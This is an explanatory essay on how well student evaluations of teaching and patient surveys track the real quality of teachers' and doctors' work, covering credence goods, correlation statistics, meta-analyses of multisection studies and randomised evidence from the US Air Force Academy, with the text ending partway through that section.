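# Student and patient ratings as evidence of professional quality, and what they imply for user ratings of AI

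## How a client's rating can be tested against the quality of the work

Universities routinely ask students to rate their teachers, and hospitals routinely ask patients to rate their care. The American Sociological Association's *Statement on Student Evaluations of Teaching* (2019) describes student questionnaires as the most common way to evaluate university teaching in North America for hiring, tenure, promotion, contract renewal and merit raises. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, bases part of its payment to many hospitals on a patient survey.

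Institutions ask students and patients to rate professionals who know more than they do. These ratings may still be informative, because students notice when an explanation makes no sense and patients notice when they get worse. Researchers can test whether the ratings measure professional quality by comparing them with evidence other than the client's opinion, such as marks in a common exam, records of whether the doctor prescribed the right drug, and patient survival.

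### What a client can observe

Economists call services of this kind credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot readily judge their quality even after use. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. It added to Phillip Nelson's 1970 distinction between goods that a buyer can judge before paying, such as a coat, and goods that a buyer can judge only by using them, such as a restaurant meal. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) point out in *Credence goods in the literature* that only the expert can tell beforehand what the client needs, and that the client often cannot verify afterwards what they got.

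In car repair, the standard example, the owner can tell only whether the fault is gone. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that a driver cannot tell a needed adjustment from an unnecessary new engine, since both put the car back on the road. A patient who recovers after a course of antibiotics is in a similar position, and also can't be sure the drugs caused the recovery, because many infections clear up on their own.

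Most of this literature is about fraud, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in experts' skill. But lack of skill is a larger problem for ratings than fraud, because an honest, kind doctor who is wrong may leave a patient as content as a doctor who is right, at least for a while.

Few services are credence goods in every respect, though. In *An evaluation of course evaluations* (2014), the statistician Philip Stark and the teaching specialist Richard Freishtat write that students are well placed to report things such as the pace of a course, whether they could hear the lecturer and read the board, and how excited or bored they were. They also include clarity, but caution that hard material can make a clear teacher seem unclear. Patients likewise know how long they waited and whether the doctor was courteous. But clients have to infer, partly from what they observed, whether the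 learning will last or the diagnosis is correct.

The part of the work that clients must infer is usually called technical quality. It means whether the professional did the right thing correctly, judged by clinical standards or by results. *What matters to you?*, a study of Norwegian patients with colorectal cancer, recounts Avedis Donabedian's distinction between the technical processes of diagnosis and treatment and the interpersonal ones. Donabedian held that the interpersonal side affects the technical side, because doctors learn what they need to know by talking with patients. This is a decent reason to expect some link between ratings and technical quality, but how strong the link is remains an open question.

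### The questionnaires

Student evaluation of teaching (SET) usually means a short form that students fill in near the end of term. Since 1975 the University of California, Berkeley, has asked students to rate an instructor's overall teaching effectiveness from 1 to 7. The University of Texas at Austin's *Questionnaire Overview* describes another common format, in which students agree or disagree with statements. The university converts the answers to numbers from 5 to 1, then averages them by course, instructor or department. Stark and Freishtat object to averaging because the numbers are labels for ordered categories, and averaging makes two ratings of 5 equivalent to a 3 and a 7. They object more strongly to the Berkeley question, because it asks students to rate effectiveness, which they have to infer.

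American patient surveys mostly avoid asking for that. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) began developing a family of surveys called the Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (CAHPS) in 1995. According to AHRQ's *About the CAHPS Program and Surveys*, they concentrate on aspects of quality that consumers are best qualified to assess, such as communication and access. The hospital version, HCAHPS, now has 32 questions and goes to a random sample of adult inpatients between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge, according to the *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Most of the questions are about particular events, such as how often nurses explained things clearly, but patients also give the hospital an overall rating and say whether they would recommend it. The results make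 up a quarter of the score that Medicare uses to adjust hospital payments for performance.

Review websites average the ratings of whoever chooses to review a professor or doctor, without drawing a sample. Surveys have a milder form of the same problem, because many people never reply. Stark and Freishtat give the example of a class in which half the students respond and their average rating is 2 out of 7. The average for the whole class could be anything from 1.5 to 4.5, depending on what the other half thinks.

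Researchers also distinguish between patient satisfaction and patient experience, both of which a survey can measure. Satisfaction is how pleased patients are with their care, which depends on what they expected. Experience is what they report happened. AHRQ's *What Is Patient Experience?* makes this distinction and calls equating the two a common misconception. Two patients who receive identical care may report the same experience but differ in satisfaction because one expected more.

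Reports of experience and evaluations are hard to separate in practice. *When the patient is the expert* (Larson, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) discusses a survey question about how often staff described a new medicine's side effects in a way the patient could understand. Asking whether the description was understandable makes the question partly an evaluation, rather than only a report of an event. *A move toward patient dissatisfaction?* (Pedersen, Vaag and colleagues, 2026) adds that most experience questionnaires contain both kinds of item and that researchers tend to use "experience" and "satisfaction" interchangeably. A study's title is therefore a poor guide to what it measured. Even a factual report of experience doesn't measure technical quality, because a patient can accurately report that the doctor explained the treatment without knowing that it was the wrong one.

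Raw results are a poor standard for testing ratings because they also depend on the people being served. A teacher with well-prepared students will have good exam marks, and a hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths. Researchers often use value-added instead, an estimate of how much one teacher or doctor changes outcomes after allowing for differences between the people they serve. In teaching, the simplest version predicts each student's mark from earlier marks and background, subtracts the prediction from the actual mark, and averages the differences over the teacher's students. If a class was predicted to average 68 and averaged 71, the estimate for its teacher is +3, some of which will be luck.

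### Reading a correlation

Studies usually report the link between ratings and quality as a correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1. Suppose five teachers teach parallel classes in one course, and all the students sit the same exam.

| Class | Average rating | Average exam mark | Rating, standardised | Mark, standardised | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.6 | 72 | -1.41 | 0 | 0 |
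| B | 3.8 | 70 | -0.71 | -0.71 | 0.5 |
| C | 4.0 | 68 | 0 | -1.41 | 0 |
| D | 4.2 | 76 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| E | 4.4 | 74 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.0 |

Standardising a score means subtracting the average of its column and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) explains that the correlation is the average of the products of the paired standardised scores. Here the products add up to 2.5, and dividing by five gives r = .5. The square of r, .25, is the share of variance that ratings and marks have in common.

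A dean or a patient usually wants to know how likely it is that the higher-rated of two professionals is better. These five teachers form ten pairs, and in six of them the teacher with the higher rating also has the higher exam average.

For a large population there is a formula. If ratings and quality are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they are related along a straight line with bell-shaped scatter), the probability is

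1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, credits the formula to a 1994 article by Dunlap. To derive it, subtract the second professional's rating from the first's, and do the same for quality. The two differences have the same correlation, r, as rating and quality. Both can be written as combinations of two independent bell-curve quantities that, plotted against each other, form a round cloud in which every direction from the centre is equally likely. When the two differences have the same sign, the professional with the higher rating also has the higher quality. These cases fill two opposite wedges of the cloud, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing the sum of the two angles by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

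If ratings and quality of work correlate at r = .5, the higher-rated of two professionals has exactly a two-in-three chance of doing the better work. The chance is about 64% at r = .43, a long-quoted estimate for student ratings and exam results, and 56% at r = .18, a figure from research on patient surveys and clinical quality. It is 54% at r = .12 and 50% at r = 0. For comparison, Liu and colleagues use Karl Pearson's 1896 data on the heights of fathers and sons, where r was .40. The taller of two fathers has the taller son about 63% of the time.

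These percentages are averages over all pairs, including pairs with nearly equal ratings. A larger gap in ratings is stronger evidence of a difference in quality. Under the same assumptions, when two professionals' ratings are two standard deviations apart, the chance that the higher-rated one is better is about 75% for r = .43 and 60% for r = .18.

The assumptions matter as well. Ratings often bunch near the top of the scale instead of forming a bell curve, and r measures only straight-line relationships. Ratings might reliably identify a few very bad teachers but fail to separate the rest, and they would then be useful even though r was low. Pedersen and colleagues argue similarly that in medicine, dissatisfaction is a clear sign that something went wrong, but high satisfaction is only weak evidence that everything went right.

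### Why the observed correlation can mislead

Suppose a study finds r = .2. The underlying relationship could be stronger or weaker than that, or could run the other way.

One reason is noise in either measure, which pulls r towards zero. An average from twelve students depends heavily on which twelve turned up, and an exam mark depends on which questions were set. By the standard formula, the observed correlation is the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a measure's reliability is the share of its variance that is not noise. A true correlation of .5, with reliabilities of .7 for the ratings and .8 for the exam, will appear as about .37. CMS guards against noise by publishing a hospital's HCAHPS results only if it has at least 25 completed surveys, and star ratings only if it has at least 100.

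Researchers can use the formula in reverse to estimate what r would be with perfect measures. When the purpose is practical, I'd be most wary of this step, because a dean has only the noisy ratings to go on. It then makes sense to correct for noise in the exam, but correcting for noise in the ratings makes them look more accurate than they are.

High reliability does not establish validity, the degree to which a rating measures what people use it to measure. Stark and Freishtat illustrate this with bathroom scales, a hundred of which may agree on your weight but still be no good for measuring your height.

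A narrow range of quality also lowers r. Medical schools and licensing boards keep most incompetent people from practising, so a study of working doctors compares people who have already been screened for competence. If r would be .5 across everyone who might have become a doctor, and selection halves the spread of quality without changing the scatter of ratings at any given level of quality, then r falls to about .28 among practising doctors. The drop doesn't reflect a defect in the raters, but the lower figure is the relevant one for a patient choosing between two licensed doctors, because that patient faces the narrow range. A study that includes only the best and worst performers can have the opposite problem and produce a higher r than anyone would find in ordinary use.

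Confounding is harder to deal with, because a third factor that influences both the rating and the outcome can raise or lower r. Stark and Freishtat describe students who seek out lenient graders, reward them with high ratings for an easy A, and then choose lenient graders again for the follow-on course. Their later good grades seem to justify the first teacher's high ratings, even though the students may not have learned much. In medicine, the most obvious confounder is illness. Very sick patients may give lower ratings because they feel wretched, and they are also more likely to die, whatever the quality of their care. CMS adjusts HCAHPS scores for patient characteristics and for whether people answered by post, phone or web, but such adjustments can only account for factors that somebody recorded.

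The correlation also depends on whether a study compares individuals or groups. In the same data, r can be positive among individual students and negative among class averages. This could happen if the students who learned most in each class gave the highest ratings, but the most demanding teacher had the best exam average and the lowest average rating. Averaging also smooths out individual moods, which can make r much larger among classes or hospitals than among the people in them. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for applying a group result to individuals without further evidence. CMS intends HCAHPS scores for comparing hospitals, and a hospital's high score is not evidence about any one of its surgeons.

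Random assignment reduces the confounding caused by which students end up with which teachers. If a registrar assigns students to teachers by lottery, able students and seekers of easy grades will be spread about evenly across the classes, apart from chance. Differences in later results then reflect the teachers (or the hour of the class, or the room) much more than the students. All the classes still need to take the same exam, since teachers who set and mark their own can raise grades without raising learning. Random assignment also doesn't correct for noisy ratings or a narrow range of quality.

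Universities can sometimes assign students to teachers by lottery. Patients mostly choose their doctors or go to the nearest hospital, so medical researchers have had to rely far more on statistical adjustment.

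## Meta-analyses of student ratings and exam results

Universities often split a large introductory course into parallel classes, called sections in the US, which have different teachers but take the same final exam. Multisection studies compare the sections' student ratings with their exam results. Much of the case for ratings as a measure of teaching quality comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of these studies. The pooled correlation between ratings and exam results was .43 in 1981. In 2017 it was .12 or slightly below zero, depending on which studies were included. It fell partly because of better handling of small studies and partly because of newer, larger ones.

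### How a multisection study works

The psychologists Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, describe the ideal study for testing whether student ratings reflect learning. A course has many classes with the same outline and assessments. The university randomly assigns students to the classes, and a different teacher takes each one. Students in every class rate their teachers at the same point before the final exam, then all sit the same exam. The researcher correlates the classes' average ratings with their average exam marks. If students learn more from the teachers they rate highly, classes with high ratings should also have high marks.

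Because the design keeps to one course, it avoids comparing a popular elective with compulsory statistics. Both supporters and critics of ratings accept it. In 1990 Abrami, d'Apollonia and Cohen, who support ratings, called it the strongest way to assess whether ratings predict the learning that teachers produce.

Few real studies meet the ideal, because students mostly choose their own classes. If the most able students sign up early and take the teachers with the best reputations, those teachers will have high ratings and high exam averages even if they teach no better than their colleagues. Some researchers therefore compare ratings with value-added instead of raw exam marks, predicting marks from earlier grades or an ability test. Uttl and colleagues found 97 multisection studies, 34 of which adjusted for prior ability in some such way.

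### The estimates from 1981 to 2009

*Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (Cohen, 1981), the meta-analysis that established the reputation of student ratings, combined 68 courses from 41 reports. Exam results correlated at .43 with the overall rating of the instructor and at .47 with the overall rating of the course, though the second figure came from only 22 courses. The correlations were similar for ratings of the teacher's skill (.50) and of how well the teacher structured the course (.47). Cohen concluded that students do "a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers" by how much they have learned.

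Hundreds of later publications cited the result, and advice for new lecturers began to include it. Benton and Cashin open *Student Ratings of Teaching* with a 2009 teaching handbook's statement that students of highly rated teachers get higher marks in final exams.

That reading fits poorly with one of Cohen's secondary findings, that the correlations were larger when students knew their final grades before they rated the teacher. These students may have had a better idea of how much they had learned. But students who had done well may also have been grateful, in which case ratings would follow marks without anyone having judged the teaching.

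In 1989, Kenneth Feldman reanalysed 48 of the multisection studies in Cohen's collection to find which of 31 aspects of teaching had ratings that correlated most strongly with exam results. Preparation and organisation came first at .57, followed by clarity at .56, both higher than Cohen's figures. The ranking makes sense because students can observe these qualities fairly directly.

Other researchers got lower figures and disagreed about which studies qualified. In 1982 Dowell and Neal found five studies that controlled for ability, with an average of .26. A year later Cohen applied the same criteria, reported finding 40 studies, and got an average of .38.

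In 2009 Dennis Clayson pooled 42 studies. The unweighted average correlation between ratings and exam results was .33, but it fell to .13 when Clayson gave larger studies more weight, which was not significantly different from zero. Clayson also found that older studies and smaller studies tended to report stronger correlations, but attributed the disagreement with Cohen mainly to differences between teachers, topics and disciplines.

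The .13 is unreliable because Clayson entered Cohen's whole meta-analysis as a single study of 35 classes, when it actually covered 35 studies with hundreds of classes between them. The drop from .33 was still a useful clue that large and small studies disagreed, since weighting by size should make little difference if they agree.

### How small studies raised the average

A course with 240 students in eight classes supplies eight pairs of averages, so its sample size is eight. Of the 97 studies in the 2017 collection, 40 had ten classes or fewer and only 17 had thirty or more. With so few points, r varies widely from study to study. In 1953 A. W. Bendig published two studies of introductory psychology, each with five classes, that found correlations of about .9 and -.80.

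Chance on its own would not bias an average, because it pushes r down about as often as up. Bias enters when authors and journals prefer significant results, meaning results that would be unlikely if the true correlation were zero. A study of n classes passes the usual 5% test when r is larger than

t/√(t² + n − 2)

where t is a critical value from standard tables, 2.45 for eight classes and 2.05 for thirty. That gives a threshold of about .71 for eight classes and .36 for thirty. With five classes the threshold is .88, and with 190, the largest study in the collection, it is only .14.

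If the true correlation is .2 and many researchers each study eight classes, about one in fifteen researchers will get a significant positive result, and each of them will report an r of at least .71. If journals publish only those studies, readers will conclude that ratings are an excellent guide to learning.

Equal weighting then made matters worse. Cohen averaged the studies without regard to size, so Bendig's five classes with r = .90 counted for as much as a mathematics course with 75 classes and r = .27. Meta-analysts normally convert each r to

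z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

because the chance variance of z is about 1/(n − 3) whatever the true correlation. The simplest method, which assumes one true correlation for all courses, weights each study by n − 3. The mathematics course would then count 36 times as much as Bendig's. Uttl and colleagues prefer a random-effects model, which lets the true correlation vary from course to course. It evens out the weights considerably, so that a study of 190 classes counts about eight times as much as a study of five.

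Uttl and colleagues call correlations above .9 impossibly high. Such correlations are too high to be accurate estimates of the real relationship, because noise in ratings and exams would keep the expected correlation below .9 even if the relationship were perfect. With reliabilities of .7 and .8, for example, the maximum expected correlation is about .75. But a study of five or eight classes can exceed that maximum by chance, so these figures more likely reflect small samples than calculation errors.

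Selective publication is also only part of the explanation. Most of the correlations Cohen collected were not statistically significant, but journals published them anyway. Many also came from articles that reported several correlations at once, so a journal that accepted the article published the weak results along with the strong. In 1974, for example, Sullivan and Skanes reported correlations from -.28 to .57 for a series of courses at one university.

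### Funnel plots and corrections

A funnel plot shows whether small studies tend to find higher or lower correlations than large ones. Each study is a dot, with its correlation on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical, so the largest studies are at the top. If studies differ only by chance, the dots form an upside-down funnel, with large studies clustered near the true value and small ones spread evenly to either side below them. A gap at the bottom left suggests that small studies with low or negative correlations were never published. It could also mean that small studies find stronger correlations for some other reason, and the plot cannot distinguish between these explanations.

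Trim-and-fill adjusts the average of a meta-analysis when its funnel plot is lopsided. The procedure removes the unmatched studies on the crowded side and finds the centre of those that remain. It then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the empty side, and averages the real and invented studies.

Limit meta-analysis fits a line showing how the estimate changes as studies become more precise, then extends that line to a hypothetical study of unlimited size, where small-study effects should disappear. Uttl and colleagues also tried two simpler methods, averaging only studies with thirty or more classes and averaging only the most precise tenth of studies. They cite simulations in which limit meta-analysis and averaging the most precise tenth perform best.

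They had to reconstruct Cohen's data before applying these methods, because the 1981 article did not list the individual correlations. They took the correlations from a microfilm of Cohen's doctoral dissertation and the number of classes in each study from the original reports. They dropped a few studies that broke Cohen's own rules, such as two of military trainees.

In Cohen's data, the correlation between the overall instructor rating and exam results fell from .43 to .38 under the random-effects model, .33 after trim-and-fill and .27 in the limit meta-analysis (95% interval .10 to .42). The standard test for funnel-plot asymmetry gave p = .055, just short of significance. The correlation therefore remains positive after correction, but it accounts for about 7% of the variance in exam results instead of 18%.

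Feldman's correlations held up much less well. The correlation for preparation and organisation fell from .57 to .05, and the one for clarity fell from .56 to .11, though both intervals run from below zero to above .3, so a moderate link is still possible. The corrected estimate for Clayson's data was .06 after excluding the stray meta-analysis and one study that had no common exam.

### The 2017 results

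Uttl and colleagues then assembled a new collection of studies by searching four databases up to January 2016 and following citations backwards and forwards. To be included, a study had to compare several classes of one university course, use the same rating form and the same objective test throughout, and correlate class averages rather than individual students' scores. The search produced 51 articles containing the 97 studies. When a study reported a correlation adjusted for prior ability, the team used that instead of the raw one.

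| Studies | Before correction | Thirty or more classes | Trim-and-fill | Limit meta-analysis (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 97 | .23 | .10 | .12 | .12 (.03 to .21) |
| All but two outliers (95) | .25 | .10 | .13 | .11 (.02 to .20) |
| With control for prior ability (34) | .16 | .08 | -.01 | -.06 (-.17 to .07) |
| With control, minus outliers (32) | .20 | .08 | .04 | -.05 (-.17 to .07) |

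The uncorrected correlation for the whole collection is .23, with an interval of .16 to .31. Trim-and-fill lowers it to .12 by adding 22 hypothetical studies. Limit meta-analysis also gives .12 for this collection, and .27 for Cohen's data. Roughly half of the drop from Cohen's .43 to .12 therefore comes from weighting and correcting, and the rest from the new collection, including its preference for ability-adjusted correlations. The largest additions were economics courses. Weinberg and Hashimoto contributed three in 2007, with 190, 119 and 85 classes and correlations of .04, -.26 and -.09.

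In a direct comparison before correction, studies that controlled for prior ability averaged .12 and the others .30. One would expect this difference if able students tend to end up with popular teachers. (The table has .16 for the controlled group because a separate analysis of those 34 studies weights them slightly differently.)

The two outliers are a 1973 economics course with eight classes (r = -.94) and a 1972 calculus course with twelve (r = -.75). Both controlled for ability. Removing them raises the uncorrected estimate for the controlled studies to .20, with an interval of .06 to .34, which excludes zero. The corrected estimate hardly changes, because the two studies were on the sparse side of the funnel plot. Without them, the remaining small studies are distributed more unevenly, so the correction is larger.

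Some universities judge teachers by the average of all the questions on the form instead of a single overall rating. This average correlated slightly less with exam results, at .17 before correction and .09 after it for the full collection, and .06 before correction and -.02 after it for the controlled studies.

### Are ratings and learning unrelated?

The subtitle of the 2017 paper states that ratings and learning "are not related". Its abstract reports no significant correlations across all the multisection studies, but the paper's own figures don't support this. For all 97 studies, the corrected estimate is .12, and its interval excludes zero. The estimate is zero only when the analysis both corrects for small studies and includes only those that controlled for ability.

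The restriction is justified because students mostly chose their classes, so studies without any control for ability can't separate the effect of teaching from the ability of the students. If the two groups of studies disagree, the controlled ones deserve more trust.

The correction is more open to question. Among the 34 controlled studies, one test of whether small studies give higher estimates was not significant (p = .113), but another was (p = .003). Without the correction, the interval runs from -.02 to .32, which is compatible with no link or with one not far below Cohen's estimate.

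The result also depends heavily on one article. Weinberg and Hashimoto's three economics courses supply nearly 400 of the roughly 1,040 classes in the controlled group, so they dominate any method that gives larger studies more weight. The other eight controlled studies with at least thirty classes have an average correlation of about .18, based on the figures Uttl and colleagues list. Seven of those eight date from before 1981, and the eighth, from 2012, found a correlation of .21 across 82 classes. This is no reason to discard the economics courses, which are among the best data available, but the result might have been different if the largest studies had covered another subject, such as chemistry or French.

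The studies' results also vary more than chance would explain. In the controlled group, about 72% of the variation is due to differences between the studies rather than chance. An average near zero could therefore hide some courses where students give better teachers higher ratings and others where they give them lower ones.

Noise may also make a real link look weaker than it is. Teachers of parallel classes follow the same outline and prepare students for the same exam, so they may differ little in how much their students learn. If only a third of the variance in class exam averages came from the teachers, an observed correlation of .12 would correspond to about .21 between ratings and the teachers' true effect on marks, which is still far below .43.

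Uttl and colleagues also argue on non-statistical grounds that a sizeable link between ratings and learning would be surprising. Learning depends heavily on intelligence, prior knowledge and motivation, and in experiments by Kruger and Dunning weak students greatly overestimated their own performance. This argument is weaker than the statistical one, because if every class has a similar share of overconfident students, they will raise all the averages by about the same amount and leave the ranking of teachers unchanged.

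Across the 97 studies, the link between ratings and exam results is probably either small and positive or absent. The difference hardly matters to a dean, because at r = .12 the higher-rated of two teachers has the better results about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link.

### Who ran the studies

Small early studies often came from people who designed or sold rating forms. In *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019) used CVs and other publications to check the jobs of the researchers behind the same 97 studies. Few of the articles declared any conflict of interest. Uttl, Cnudde and White learned only from a tax case that Lawrence Aleamoni, a well-known researcher in the field, and his family owned all the shares in the company that publishes his rating form.

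They recorded whether any author worked for a company or organisation that sells ratings, was an administrator responsible for evaluating staff, worked in a unit that evaluates teaching, or had designed a widely used form. They then sorted the studies by the most serious tie.

| Most serious tie | Studies | Average r | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller of rating forms | 15 | .57 | .41 to .70 |
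| Administrator | 24 | .33 | .21 to .45 |
| Evaluation unit | 12 | .25 | .03 to .44 |
| Designer of a form only | 3 | .15 | -.16 to .43 |
| None known | 43 | .06 | -.04 to .16 |

The gradient is striking, but the word "explains" in the title is too strong. The fifteen studies at the top of the gradient come from three lead authors, John Centra, Peter Frey and Herbert Marsh. All fifteen date from before 1981, and twelve had thirteen classes or fewer. The 69 studies from before 1981 average .31 and the 28 later ones .06, nearly the same difference as between studies by authors with and without ties. Of the 43 studies without a known tie, 25 are from 1981 or later, compared with only three of the 54 with one. Uttl, Cnudde and White compare the studies on one factor at a time, so they cannot tell how much each factor contributes.

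In their table, the 18 early studies without a known tie average about .1, well below the .31 for all early studies. This suggests that authorship mattered in addition to date, but the evidence is weak because those 18 results range from -.94 to .92.

The top row also has a more charitable explanation. Centra, Frey and Marsh used carefully developed questionnaires, which may pick up good teaching that a department's homemade form misses. But the most polished forms mostly belonged to people who sold them, so these data can't separate the effect of a form's quality from the effect of its owner's interests.

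Lecturers whose promotion depends on student ratings have the opposite conflict of interest, because they have a motive to find the ratings worthless. The 2019 analysis did not code for this.

Researchers may also favor ratings for non-financial reasons. The University of Kansas's Center for Teaching Excellence cites Clayson (2021) as saying that a fairly small group of researchers with a "philosophical and practitioner affinity" for student evaluation did much of the early work.

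### The defence of ratings

Until 2017, defenders of student ratings could cite an average correlation with exam results that seemed settled. Marsh wrote in 2007 that multisection studies supported the validity of ratings perhaps more than any other line of research. In 1999, Abrami and d'Apollonia had put the correlation at .47 after a correction. Wright and Jenkins-Guarnieri (2011) pooled nine meta-analyses, covering 193 studies, and found a small-to-medium overall effect. But pooling meta-analyses cannot remove a bias they share, and in this field they often share underlying studies, as Feldman's and Cohen's did.

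Other defences of student ratings cover far more than exam results. In guidance for promotion committees, Linse (2017) argues that research generally refutes common misconceptions about ratings. IDEA, a non-profit that sells a rating form to universities, makes a similar case against calls to abolish ratings in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*.

The most detailed defence published after 2017 also comes from IDEA. *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research* (Benton and Li, 2019) gives readers a checklist for studies that criticise ratings. It covers whether the researchers showed that their questionnaire and exam were reliable, whether they ruled out rival explanations, and whether the results would hold elsewhere. These demands are reasonable and also apply to the multisection studies, which use many different forms and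 exams of uneven quality. But Benton and Li do not discuss the 2017 meta-analysis, and Cohen's average would do badly on the same checklist.

One result in favour of ratings comes from Benton, Duchon and Pallett (2013), who followed students through a course with five exams. The teacher had classed two learning objectives as relevant and ten as minor or unimportant. Students who reported more progress on the relevant objectives did better on four of the five exams and in the course overall, while reported progress on the other ten had almost no connection with marks. So students seem to know something about their own learning, and were not just giving high ratings out of goodwill. But they all had the same teacher, so the study could only compare them with their classmates. A dean comparing teachers needs to know whether students learned more than they would have in another class.

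In 1999, Abrami and d'Apollonia also defended ratings on the grounds that standards can be too high as well as too low, and that ratings help to identify teachers who match their demands to what students can manage. Uttl and colleagues reply that this lets students set the standards, and that a teacher who prepares students properly for the next course may get lower ratings as a result. The multisection studies can't settle this, because most of them test students only at the end of the same course.

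At least one prominent defender of student ratings has partly changed position. According to Sievers (2020), in *Bibliography (Brief) on Student Evaluations and Bias*, Betsy Barre, then at Rice University's teaching centre, reviewed the research in 2015 and judged ratings an imperfect but useful measure of teaching. In 2018 Barre reversed some of those conclusions in light of newer studies, and has since said that universities should never use ratings alone or to compare teachers. Sievers also notes that Cohen's meta-analysis covers students and courses from the 1960s and 1970s, and that researchers have hardly studied written comments, although evaluators at Sievers's own university say they focus on these most.

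Most work since then suggests that ratings are poor evidence of learning. Gilbert and Gilbert (2025), in *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*, base the conclusion in their title on an observational study. The preprint *Student Evaluations of Teaching Fail to Predict Learning* (2025) includes a meta-analysis of 89 studies. Neither settles how to correct for small studies in the older literature.

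Universities that rely on ratings could misjudge teachers even if ratings correlated moderately with teaching quality. In a 2020 paper whose abstract Sievers reproduces, Justin Esarey and Natalie Valdes used a computer simulation in which ratings had such a correlation, were highly reliable and carried no bias against any group. More than a quarter of the simulated teachers in the bottom fifth for ratings were still better than the median teacher.

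A bell-curve calculation with Cohen's r = .43 gives about the same answer, 26%. With r = .12, the figure rises to 43%, compared with 50% for picking teachers at random. Esarey and Valdes recommend combining ratings with other imperfect measures, which produced fairer results in their simulation than ratings alone.

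## Students assigned to teachers at random: the US Air Force Academy and Bocconi

In most multisection studies, students chose their own classes and took the exam at the end of the same course, too early to show whether the learning would last. Economists avoided both problems by studying the US Air Force Academy and Bocconi University in Milan, where administrators assigned students to teachers at random and the students then had to take a fixed set of later courses. In both places, students of highly rated teachers did better in the current course and worse in later ones, though the evidence for the later result is weaker.

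### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the academy between 2000 and 2007. All students take about thirty compulsory courses, whatever their main subject. Even a student who struggled through introductory calculus and wants to study humanities has to take Calculus II and several engineering courses.

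New students take a placement exam that determines their first mathematics course. The registrar's algorithm then distributes women evenly across the classes, places the men recruited as athletes, and finally places everyone else. Within each group, it assigns students to classes at random, and they cannot choose their teachers. To check that the assignment was random, Carrell and West compared each real class with 10,000 simulated ones drawn from the same course. Four of their 160 tests for uneven ability were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance.

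Classes averaged 20 students, followed the same syllabus and took the same exams at the same time. The calculus professors divided the marking by question, so one marked the first question for every student in the course, another marked the second, and so on. Professors could not set their own graded quizzes or assignments, so a lenient professor had almost no way to raise the marks of one class. The main results therefore cover introductory calculus and the nine later courses that require it, including physics, statistics and aeronautics.

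Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's value-added twice. The first estimate used students' calculus marks, adjusted for their admission test scores, school record and other background, and for the ability of their classmates. The second kept students grouped by their calculus professor but used their marks in the nine follow-on courses, adjusted for the professors who taught those courses. They call the second measure "deep learning", though strictly it is an effect on later marks.

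They also tested whether the assignment was random by estimating the effect of Calculus II professors on the marks their students already had in Calculus I. Professors cannot affect earlier marks, so any apparent effect would mean that the random assignment had failed. The estimated effect was practically zero.

Professors made a small difference to marks. Students whose calculus professor was one standard deviation above average scored higher by about 5% of the standard deviation in student marks, or roughly half a point on a course mark that averaged 78 out of 100. The effect on later courses was about the same size. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the calculus figure runs from about 1% to 23%.

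### How the calculus ratings compared with both results

Carrell and West then compared each professor's two value-added estimates with the professor's career average on the student questionnaire. The table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower value-added was for each extra point on the rating scale.

| Question on the form | Value-added in calculus | Value-added in later courses |
| --- | --- | --- |
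| Clear, well-organised instruction | .51 | -.46 |
| Value of the questions and problems raised | .70 | -.59 |
| Knowledge of the material | .56 | -.44 |
| The course as a whole | .49 | -.39 |
| Amount you learned | .59 | -.47 |
| Effectiveness in facilitating my learning | .54 | -.45 |

All six figures for calculus are significant at the 5% level. Of the six for later courses, three are significant at the 5% level and three only at the 10% level. The pattern was the same when students were asked how much they had learned.

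Carrell and West ranked the professors by their ratings on the question about facilitating learning. These ratings correlated at .36 with value-added in calculus and at -.31 with value-added in later courses. At those values, the higher-rated of two professors has better results in calculus about 62% of the time and better results in later courses about 40% of the time. One professor ranked sixth in the ratings, seventh in value-added in calculus and last in value-added in later courses.

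The .36 supports the case for ratings. It comes from a study with random assignment and joint marking, and it is well above the .12 that Uttl and colleagues found by pooling multisection studies. Students at the academy could apparently tell, to a modest degree, which professors were preparing them well for the exam.

The -.31 is harder to interpret. According to the abstract, professors who are good at raising current marks harm their students' later achievement, but the paper's main statistical model gives only weak support for this. Its figures imply a correlation of about -.15 between a professor's effects on current marks and on later achievement, with an interval so wide that the true correlation could easily be positive. But the rankings give a correlation of -.68.

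Part of this gap probably comes from how Carrell and West estimated the effects of individual professors. They used shrinkage estimates, which pull results based on little data towards the average. Their model also allows for class-level luck, such as students who happen to work well together, and in their data this luck affected calculus marks and later marks almost equally. If a professor's students do well in both, the model therefore attributes most of their success to luck. The professor's own estimated effect is then mainly the difference between the two results, so a high estimate for calculus tends to come with a low one for later courses. A rough calculation from the published variances, assuming two or three classes per professor, gives a correlation between the two sets of estimates of about -.7 when the true correlation is -.15, and about -.5 even when the true correlation is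 zero.

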